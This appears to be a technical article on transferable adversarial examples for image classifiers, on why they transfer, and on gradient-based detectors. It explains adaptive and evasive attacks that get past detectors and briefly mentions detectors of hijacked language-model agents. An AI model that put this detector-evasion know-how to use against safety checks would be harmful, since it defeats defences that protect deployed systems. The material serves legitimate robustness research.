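# Detecting transferable adversarial inputs from gradients and image frequencies

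## What a transferable adversarial input is and what a detector can observe

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a photograph, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the phenomenon and reported that many of the examples built to fool one neural network also fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different data. An adversarial example is transferable if it fools models other than the one it was built to fool. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who can rely on it doesn't need access to the internals of the system under attack.

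Researchers have proposed detecting transferable adversarial inputs by measuring the size and direction of a model's gradients, the directions in which the model stretches its inputs most, or the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image. The terms behind these measurements are easiest to define using one concrete system.

### One classifier under attack

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, as its surrogate model. The attacker has full access to the surrogate's parameters and builds the adversarial examples on it. The paper then tests the same altered images on other networks, called target models, which the attacker wants to fool and whose internals may be unknown. The test set holds 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels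 with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per image.

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed. Wang and colleagues set ε at 16/255, so no colour value may change by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A limit on the largest single change is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe two other common norms, ℓ0 (the number of altered pixels) and ℓ2 (ordinary Euclidean distance), and acknowledge that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

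Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. If every one of the 150,528 values moves by 16/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 24. Changing one colour value of one pixel from zero to full has an ℓ2 length of only 1, but that change is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. A detection result at "small ε" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

### The attacks that later experiments use

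The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest of these attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculate whether raising each pixel value would increase the model's loss, the error score that training lowers. They then shift every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, all in one step. These tiny shifts are enough because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) includes a demonstration in which FGSM with ε at 0.007 changes a model's prediction from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

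The basic iterative method (BIM), which Wang and colleagues call I-FGSM, applies FGSM many times with a small step. After each step, it clips any value that has left the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same kind of step, usually from a random starting point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

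*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. It treats the model as linear near the image, steps to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the model's label changes), and repeats until the label changes. On the GoogLeNet network, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. The Carlini-Wagner attack also keeps the perturbation small, by minimising its size and a misclassification loss together. Its confidence setting pushes the result further past the boundary, so two papers that both report "Carlini-Wagner" may have tested rather different inputs.

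AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) present in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks and requires no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and the others are two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack, the last of which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and in all but two cases found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported.

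### How often the examples transfer

The table from Wang and colleagues' benchmark shows the share of the altered images that each network misclassifies. Swin and ViT are vision transformers, which differ in design from the convolutional networks above them.

| Model | FGSM | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
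| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |

The basic iterative method fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than FGSM to every target. Other attacks transfer better than both. GRA, in the same benchmark, reaches a success rate of 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT.

General fragility to noise does not fully explain transfer. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples on a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and these examples fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Random noise of larger average size never fooled the smaller network.

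Papers count transfer in two ways, and the choice can change the figure a lot. Wang and colleagues count every altered image, whether or not it fooled the surrogate, which is how FGSM can score higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) keeps only the examples that fooled the surrogate and reports what fraction of those also fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines its "fooling rate" the same way. Kurakin and colleagues report 13% on the filtered count and 32% when they count every altered image, for one iterative attack between two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random training conditions. Part of the gap must come from ordinary mistakes, since an Inception v3 network gets about 22% of clean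 images wrong.

### Was it attacked, and will it transfer?

Attack detection means deciding whether someone altered an input to fool a model, while transfer prediction means deciding whether the alteration will also fool another model. The two are easy to confuse, and most published detectors address only attack detection.

The basic iterative column shows how much attack detection can differ from transfer prediction. ResNet-50 misclassifies 996 of the 1,000 altered images, while ViT misclassifies 75. A detector that flagged all 1,000 would catch every attack but would not identify the 75 images that fool ViT. The correct transfer prediction for an image also depends on the target model, since VGG-16 misclassifies 365 of the same images. Whether an example transfers depends on both the models and how the attacker searched for it.

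Some altered images fail to fool any model. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes a detector, reports these failed attacks separately from successful ones and from legitimate images. An alarm on a failed attack can be an early warning, whereas an alarm on a legitimate image is always a mistake. Unless otherwise stated, the paper's "detection rate" covers only successful attacks. A rate computed over all altered images would also include failed attacks, and neither rate measures whether an attack transfers to a second model.

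### Gradients, Jacobians and frequencies

In the running example, the input gradient at a given image is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. If the list is treated as a vector, its magnitude measures how sensitive the loss is near this image, and its direction is the mix of small changes that raises the loss fastest. Two other quantities have similar names. The weight gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The image gradient is the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels and involves no model.

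Computing a loss requires a label, but a deployed detector does not have the true one. It has to substitute something, most naturally the model's predicted label.

The size of the input gradient also depends on things unrelated to any attack. Croce and Hein point out that the gradient of the standard loss shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the label approaches certainty. Multiplying all of the model's raw class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero until they scaled the scores down. A small gradient may therefore only reflect the model's confidence, and a threshold on gradient size that suits one network may not suit another.

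The Jacobian covers all of the model's outputs, whereas the input gradient covers only the loss. It is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input value, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that value. Computing the Jacobian requires no label, but for ResNet-50 the table has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, roughly 150 million entries, so computing it in full for every incoming image would take a lot of computation.

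Among all input perturbations of the same small ℓ2 length, those along the Jacobian's leading singular vector change the model's outputs most. The leading singular value is the ratio of the size of the output change to the size of the perturbation. Each later singular vector is the most effective direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. If a few singular values are much larger than the others, the model is sensitive along a few directions and much less sensitive along the rest. An attacker limited to small perturbations would do well to use those few directions, which is the intuition behind treating them as a signature of an attack.

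Spatial frequency is a property of the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry shading and broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. A detector can measure how much energy falls at each frequency without running the classifier, so frequency features take little compute but contain no information about any model's weak points unless the detector's designer adds it from another source.

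### What a deployed detector has to work with

A deployed detector has the received input and its own model. From these it can compute the model's outputs, inner-layer activations, input gradient, and Jacobian at that input. Its designer will normally also have clean images for setting thresholds. The detector lacks the clean original, and therefore the perturbation, as well as the surrogate model the attacker used.

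A researcher in a laboratory has all of these, having made the attack. Many statements about adversarial examples are really about the perturbation, which is the altered image minus the original.

| Quantity | Available to a deployed detector? |
|---|---|
| Input gradient of its own model at the received image | Yes, using a predicted label |
| Leading singular vectors of its own model at the received image | Yes, at some cost |
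| Frequency content of the received image | Yes |
| Frequency content of the perturbation | No, it requires the clean original |
| Angle between the perturbation and a singular vector | No, it requires the clean original |
| Gradient alignment (the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients) | No, it requires the surrogate |

A defender can approximate the quantities it cannot observe. It can train a stand-in for the surrogate, or estimate the perturbation by smoothing the image and looking at what disappears. But a finding that holds for the true perturbation may not hold for the estimate, because smoothing also removes some of the photograph's natural texture, and a perturbation of at most 16 levels in 255 can be hard to distinguish from that texture.

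The attacker's knowledge of the detector matters as well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters, and can train a copy and rely on inputs that fool the copy to fool the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to fool both it and the classifier. The attacker usually writes a new loss that is low only when both fail, then runs the same gradient search as before. Many detectors that look strong against zero-knowledge attackers fail against adaptive attacks.

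### Detection rates, false alarms and rare attacks

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. *Feature Squeezing* sets its threshold using only legitimate images, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it. But *PASA* (2024), which tests several detectors trained without attacked examples, warns that a threshold tuned to a given false-positive rate on one set of images is very unlikely to give exactly that rate on another.

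The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked input above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. It lets us compare detectors without choosing a threshold.

These figures don't depend on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are real attacks does. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%, and one input in every 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 attacks and also flag 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so about 1.9% of its alarms would be real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 95% of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real at one attack per 1,000, with the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1%.

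Some attacks fail to transfer, which further reduces the share of alarms that mark a successful attack. If attackers used the basic iterative method on ResNet-50 and the defender ran VGG-16, about 36.5% of the attacks would succeed. If the detector caught successful and failed attacks equally often, only about 0.7% of its alarms would mark an input that had fooled the model. The rate of one attack per 1,000 is illustrative, and a system under sustained attack could see far more.

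Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this arithmetic in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions, and complains that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. The AUC does not reflect this problem. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) varied the mix from equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs to ten clean inputs for each attacked one, and the AUC hardly changed.

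*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in detectors that watch for language-model agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of the traffic, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The kind of harmless traffic mattered about as much as the rarity of attacks. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs but 38.7% of the harmless runs included as hard cases. Image detectors could well have a similar weakness if their clean test images are tidier than the ones they receive in use.

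## Why some adversarial inputs transfer

An adversarial example built on one model (the surrogate) can fool another (the target) only if some of the changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. From this observation, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a short formula that relates transfer to the size of the target's input gradient and the alignment between the two models' gradients. The paper adds a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss.

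### The linear derivation

Write x for the clean image, δ for the perturbation, g for the target's input gradient at x, and ĝ for the surrogate's input gradient at the same point. Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the loss that the target reaches on the altered image, which is a matter of degree, unlike the success counts in benchmark tables. If the perturbation is small, or the target's loss is close to linear around x, then

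target loss at x + δ ≈ target loss at x + δ · g

where δ · g multiplies each pixel's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results.

The attacker doesn't know g and has to choose δ using ĝ. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation for the surrogate is a step of length ε straight along ĝ, so δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Putting this into the first formula gives

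rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of ĝ cancels out, so only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters. An attacker who has the target itself gets cos θ = 1 and the largest possible rise, ε‖g‖. The gradient size ‖g‖ therefore limits what any attack can do to the target, and the gradient alignment cos θ is the fraction of that maximum that a transferred attack achieves. Demontis and colleagues call these two quantities S and R.

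Their third quantity, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples of the same kind of data:

V = average of (loss²) − (average loss)²

with both averages taken over the training samples. V doesn't come out of the linear formula. Demontis and colleagues add it because an attack on a curved loss surface climbs to a local peak. If the peaks move whenever the training sample changes, a peak found on the surrogate probably won't be one for the target.

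### A worked example

Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 2, and the cosine is 0.3. A direct attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and a transferred attack raises it by 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a rise of 1.0 in the loss divides the probability of the correct class by about 2.7. If a two-class model starts out 90% sure of the right answer, the direct attack lowers that to 33% and changes the model's decision. The transferred attack lowers it only to 67%, which doesn't change the decision. A transferred attack would need a budget of about 0.98 to do so, compared with 0.29 for a direct attack.

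Halving the gradient length to 1 halves both rises, to 0.5 and 0.15, and the model would then stay above 50% in both cases. Shrinking the target's gradients therefore weakens both direct and transferred attacks without changing the fraction that carries over.

The formula also explains why random noise raises the loss much less than a transferred attack does. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√n, which is about 0.003 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image. A random perturbation of the same length would therefore raise the loss in this example by roughly 0.003. Even a cosine of 0.3 is about a hundred times what we would expect by chance, so it reflects something the two models have in common.

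For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best step on the linearised surrogate is FGSM, and the maximum rise is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. The fraction that transfers is the share of this sum from entries where the two gradients agree in sign, minus the share from entries where they disagree. A fraction of 0.3 means that the entries where they agree make up 65% of the sum.

### How well the formula fits

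Demontis and colleagues tested the account on two tasks. One was to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s in 784-pixel images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used linear and nonlinear support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression, ridge classifiers, neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each, where regularisation is any constraint in training that keeps a model simple. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, then attacked 1,000 test images in each of ten repetitions, with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5.

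The other task was detecting Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but, to keep the app working, could not remove any.

The table gives Pearson correlations between gradient alignment and two measures across pairs of surrogate and target models. The first column of figures uses the similarity between the perturbations built on the surrogate and on the target. The second uses the target's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a direct attack.

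| Task | Similarity of perturbations | Transferred error / direct error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Android malware | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The second column is the better test because it concerns the attack's effect on the target. The fit may be weaker on malware because that attack used an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total amount of change, whereas the cosine formula is exact only for ℓ2 perturbations.

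Gradient size behaved as predicted within each type of model. A direct attack on the digits with ε = 1 drove the weakly regularised linear SVM to 96% error and the strongly regularised one to 19%. Demontis and colleagues give a case much like the halving in the worked example in the slides for their 2019 conference talk. A nonlinear SVM had an average gradient size of 0.16 with weak regularisation and 0.08 with strong. Direct attacks on the digits at ε = 1 caused 17% error in the weakly regularised version and 10% in the strongly regularised one. At ε = 2, the error rates were 81% and 66%. The error rate doesn't halve along with the loss because an image counts as an error only once it crosses the decision boundary.

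Comparisons between different types of model fail, however. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but wasn't the most vulnerable.

Regularisation also affects how useful a model is as a surrogate. At ε = 2, attacks built on the weakly regularised linear SVM caused an average error of 22% across the targets, compared with 69% for the strongly regularised one. The gap was smaller for the neural networks, at 56% and 66%. Differences in alignment may explain the effect of regularisation. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different digits had an average cosine of 0.14, while two strongly regularised ones had 0.88. With little regularisation, a model fits peculiarities of its training sample that a model trained on other data is unlikely to share.

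The formula doesn't apply to random forests, because a decision tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Attacks built on other models still raised the forests' error on the digits to around 50% at ε = 1, about what guessing would give. For example, one tree tested whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware task, since an attack that changes only a few features doesn't affect most of the trees.

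These correlations don't establish whether alignment causes transfer, because regularisation changes gradient size, alignment and variability together. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) changes alignment directly by training models with a penalty that lowers the cosine between their gradients. The paper reports that an example that fools one of these models can fail on another, and concludes that alignment alone is a significant cause of transfer.

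### Why alignment alone is not enough

The linear formula uses the gradients at the clean image, but the gradients change as the attack moves away from that image. Researchers call a model smooth if its gradients change slowly. One measure of smoothness is σ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. σ is the curvature of the loss in the most sharply curved direction.

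If the curvature along the path stays between −σ and σ, the actual rise in loss after a step of length ε differs from the predicted rise by at most σε²/2. In the worked example, σ = 1 allows a difference of 0.125, so the transferred attack raises the loss by between 0.175 and 0.425. With σ = 8 the difference can reach 1.0, so the true change lies between −0.7 and 1.3, and the same cosine of 0.3 doesn't determine whether the attack raises or lowers the loss.

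Yang and colleagues (2021) combine the two factors in a lower bound on transfer, defined as the probability that both models classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. This definition excludes images that the target would have got wrong anyway. The bound depends on each model's ordinary error rate, the attack's success on the surrogate, the curvature of both models, and the gradient cosine. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) restates the bound with smoothness measured at the data rather than over all possible inputs.

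The bound subtracts a term proportional to √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the guarantee weakens as that angle grows. The square root is the distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1 that start at the same point and follow the gradients' directions. It is 0 when the gradients point the same way, about 1.18 when c is 0.3, and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

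In this bound, c is the lowest cosine over the data distribution, so one badly aligned image weakens the guarantee for every other image. The bound applies to a pair of models as a whole and can't be used to predict which images will transfer between them.

### The trade-off between smoothness and similarity

An attacker wants a smooth surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's. Zhang and colleagues argue that these two goals often conflict, and that this conflict explains an odd result about adversarial training, in which a model learns from both adversarial and ordinary examples. Models trained against very small perturbations make better surrogates than ordinary models, but the advantage shrinks and then reverses as the training perturbations grow. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

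One explanation is that adversarial training makes a surrogate, the model used to craft the attack, steadily smoother while its gradients drift steadily away from those of ordinary models. At small perturbation budgets, the added smoothness helps attacks transfer more than the drift hurts, but the drift has the larger effect at large budgets. It may arise because adversarial examples differ statistically from natural images, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target did.

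To check this, they tried four other ways of altering the training data: blending pairs of images, pasting patches of one image into another, blanking out patches, and softening the labels. All four reduced gradient similarity, generally by more when the alteration was stronger, and made transfer worse. Softening the labels hurt transfer even though it made the models smoother on both datasets, which is good evidence that smoothness can't always make up for lost similarity.

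They also tested training penalties that don't change the data. Penalising the size of the input gradient or the Jacobian increased smoothness most, and most reliably. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for model parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, gave less smoothness but better similarity, and sometimes produced the better surrogate. Combining it with one of the input penalties worked best. This partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer strongly regularised surrogates, though that advice was based on much smaller models and concerned averages.

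### Does the surrogate's own robustness matter?

Even if small amounts of adversarial training help transfer and large amounts hurt it, a surrogate's robustness may not predict how well its attacks transfer. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this on defended models, which are built to resist adversarial examples. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a direct AutoAttack, split the ranking into ten equal bands, and picked one model at random from each. They used these ten models as surrogates for nine attacks on the other defended models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and they concluded that robustness wasn't a significant factor.

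Ten surrogates are too few to support such a strong conclusion. With ten points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. A plain correlation also tends to miss the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe, because a curve that rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero. The surrogates also differed in more than their robustness, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied the training budget and attacked targets that had mostly had ordinary training. The two results are compatible, because Fenaux and colleagues show that a robustness score is a poor guide for choosing among published defended models, which is little evidence about the effect of changing a single model's training.

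In their experiments, it did matter whether the surrogate and the target were of the same kind. The table shows average error rates on CIFAR-10 over the nine attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| Surrogate | Error of undefended targets | Error of defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% |
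| Defended | 26.8% | 21.3% |

Against defended targets, attacks built on the defended surrogate added 9 percentage points of error, compared with 2.5 for attacks built on undefended surrogates. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, switching to the defended surrogate raised the added error from 3.4 to 17.2 points. The linear account would explain this if defended models' gradients align better with each other than with those of undefended models. That seems likely given the drift Zhang and colleagues measured, but Fenaux and colleagues recorded error rates, not gradients.

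### Attacks on the input and attacks on representations

Alignment between pixel gradients needs explaining, because two networks that differ only in their random starting point usually organise their inner layers differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks transfer when they act on the input, which all the models share, and generally don't transfer when they act on a model's internal representation, the list of numbers that an inner layer produces.

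They prove this for a simple case. One network turns an image into a representation and computes its output as a weighted sum of the representation's entries. A second network stores the same representation in rotated coordinates and rotates its weights to match. The two networks give identical outputs for every image, so any change to the pixels changes both outputs in the same way.

The same change to the representation can affect two networks differently. Suppose the representation has two entries and the first network uses the weights (1, 0). Adding 0.5 to the first entry raises its output by 0.5. If the second network's coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees relative to the first's, its weights are (0, 1), and adding 0.5 to the first entry doesn't change its output.

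For a random rotation, Gupta and colleagues calculate the harm to the second network as a fraction of the harm to the first. This fraction is again a cosine between two gradients, this time at the inner layer. Its mean is zero and its variance is 1/H, where H is the number of entries in the representation. For a layer with 512 entries, the chance that the fraction's absolute value is at least 0.3 is below about one in four billion by their formula. Two networks can therefore have perfectly aligned gradients at the pixels but almost unrelated gradients at the inner layer.

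Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and looked for a single perturbation that would push 20 images of one class into another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies that hadn't been attacked. Perturbations of an inner layer worked on the attacked copies but mostly failed on the rest. They occasionally succeeded at the first layer, perhaps because the copies had diverged least there. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget lets each value change by a quarter of its range, so these results don't show that tiny pixel perturbations would work as well.

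Attacks on representations can transfer between models if the models' representations point in similar directions. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. Representations from these versions had average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks that inserted optimised vectors before the text's own vectors transferred between the fine-tuned versions but largely failed to transfer between the independent models.

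A more extreme test of the input-space idea uses targets that share no learned representation with the surrogate. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, built attacks on VGG16, a convolutional network, and tested them on classifiers whose only input is a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each part of the image. These classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy. For the classical ones, which included nearest-neighbour and decision-tree models, FGSM always did more damage than PGD. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's repeated steps fit details of the surrogate that the edge summary discards.

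The size of the drop is hard to interpret. In cross-validation, the four classical classifiers correctly labelled only 23% to 41% of clean images, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. Hsain and colleagues also attacked the training images and fitted the final classifiers to the full set of clean features, so some of the drop may come from perturbing images that the classifiers had memorised.

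### What a defender can compute from one input

A defender who receives a single image can estimate only one quantity in the linear formula, the size of the target's gradient. The estimate is approximate because the formula uses the clean image and the correct label, and the defender has neither. The predicted label can stand in for the correct one, but it is wrong whenever the attack has worked. In a two-class model that gives the wrong class a probability of 90%, the gradient for the predicted label is nine times smaller than the gradient for the true one. Altering the image also changes the gradient, by more if the target is sharply curved.

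The defender can estimate the target's curvature at the received image with extra backward passes, but cannot estimate the surrogate's curvature or V. Estimating V would require retraining the attacker's surrogate on many samples. The surrogate's curvature and V both describe the surrogate and give no information about the perturbation in the received image.

Gradient alignment separates a transferred attack from a direct one, but it also requires the surrogate. If the defender uses a stand-in, how informative the cosine is about the real attack depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the model the attacker used. The results on defended and undefended surrogates suggest that a mismatch can make the cosine much less informative.

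## Detectors based on gradient size and direction

Several detectors use the size of the defended model's gradient at the received image, and others use its direction. Most size-based detectors assume that an attack leaves an image close to a decision boundary, where small changes to the image have a large effect on the model's output.

The five papers that propose these detectors all attack the same network they defend. Their results therefore concern attack detection, not transfer prediction.

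### Which gradient a detector measures

Some detectors use the input gradient of the model's outputs instead of its loss. Others use the weight gradient for the predicted label, and still others use the gradient with respect to a hidden layer's output. Detectors based on direction compare angles and ignore the gradient's length.

A model with two classes shows what these gradients have in common. Let m be the margin by which the score of the predicted class exceeds the score of the other class, and let p be the probability that the model gives to its prediction. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the predicted label is

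gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of m

whether we differentiate with respect to pixels, weights or a hidden layer. The size of the gradient is therefore the product of the model's doubt, 1 − p, and the steepness of the margin. If a detector differentiates the probability p instead of the loss, the first factor becomes p(1 − p), which also vanishes as the model becomes certain. Only the gradient of the raw scores has no such factor.

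Suppose the margin's gradient has length 4 everywhere.

| Image | Probability of the predicted class | Size of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Attacked, just past the boundary | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Attacked, far past the boundary | 0.999 | 0.004 |

A detector that flags gradients above 0.5 catches the first attack but misses the second. If the slope is constant, this is equivalent to flagging every image whose predicted class has a probability below 0.875. In a real network the slope varies, so the gradient can contain more information than the model's confidence, but confidence alone can change the gradient's size by several orders of magnitude.

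### Rejecting images with large gradients

The simplest of these detectors comes from Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*. They first estimate how far an attacker must move a clean image to change its label:

distance ≈ (loss at which the label changes − current loss) / size of the loss gradient

An image with a large loss gradient needs only a small perturbation to be misclassified. Finlay and colleagues hypothesise that gradient-based attacks tend to move images into regions where this gradient is large, unless the attacker penalises large gradients.

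Since the detector lacks the true label, it instead computes the input gradient of each of the model's outputs and takes its ℓ2 length. The largest length is the score, and the detector rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Finlay and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%, which gave a threshold of 2.45 for their CIFAR-10 network.

They tested the detector on images that the network had classified correctly, perturbing each one until the network misclassified it. Besides PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they used the Boundary attack, which relies only on the model's decisions, not its gradients. They also built an "evasive" Carlini-Wagner attack, whose objective also penalizes the squared size of the loss gradient.

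| Images | Flagged | Median ℓ2 size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | – |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |
| Evasive Carlini-Wagner | 22% | 0.81 |

The Boundary attack doesn't follow gradients, so its result suggests that the large gradient comes from where the image ends up. This also points to a weakness of the test, because stopping each attack at the first misclassification leaves the image right next to the boundary, where a detector of this kind should work best.

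The evasive attack escaped detection 78% of the time but needed larger perturbations. Finlay and colleagues write that the median size rose from 0.31 to 0.81, but in their table 0.31 is the median for PGD. The median for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.34, so the like-for-like increase is about 2.4-fold.

The larger perturbation may not deter an attacker. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.81, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than 4 levels out of 255. The common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. The evasive attack also penalised the loss gradient, whereas the detector thresholds the gradient of the outputs. An attack that targeted the detector's own score might do better.

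It isn't clear which of their networks Finlay and colleagues used for this test. Their undefended network had a median PGD distance of 0.09, while one of the networks they trained to have small gradients had a median of 0.31, which matches the table. But the largest score they list for that network on clean test images is 2.14, so a threshold of 2.45 would have rejected none of them. If they used a network trained to have small gradients, the detection rates may not carry over to ordinary networks.

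### Layer-by-layer gradient norms

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, replace the single threshold with a small trained classifier and use weight gradients. Their detector works as follows:

1. The network classifies the image, which gives a predicted label.
2. The detector blurs the image slightly and runs the network again.
3. It computes the loss of the blurred image's output against the label predicted for the original.
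4. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and the detector adds up the absolute values within each layer (the ℓ1 norm).
5. Logistic regression turns the resulting list, with one number per layer, into a probability that the network has misclassified the image.

The blur is meant to remove the perturbation. If it does, the network gives the blurred image its original class, which differs from the label from step 1. In the two-class formula, p is now the probability the network assigns to the step 1 label when it sees the blurred image, so the factor 1 − p can be close to 1 even if the network was certain about the attacked image. Lust and Condurache found that the blur improved performance but wasn't essential.

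Lust and Condurache tested GraN on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Two of the attacks are versions of the basic iterative method. BIM-A stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, and BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps. JSMA, another attack, changes the pixels that most influence a chosen class. For each cause of error in the table, they trained a separate detector on examples of that cause. The figures in the table are AUCs.

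| Cause of the error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
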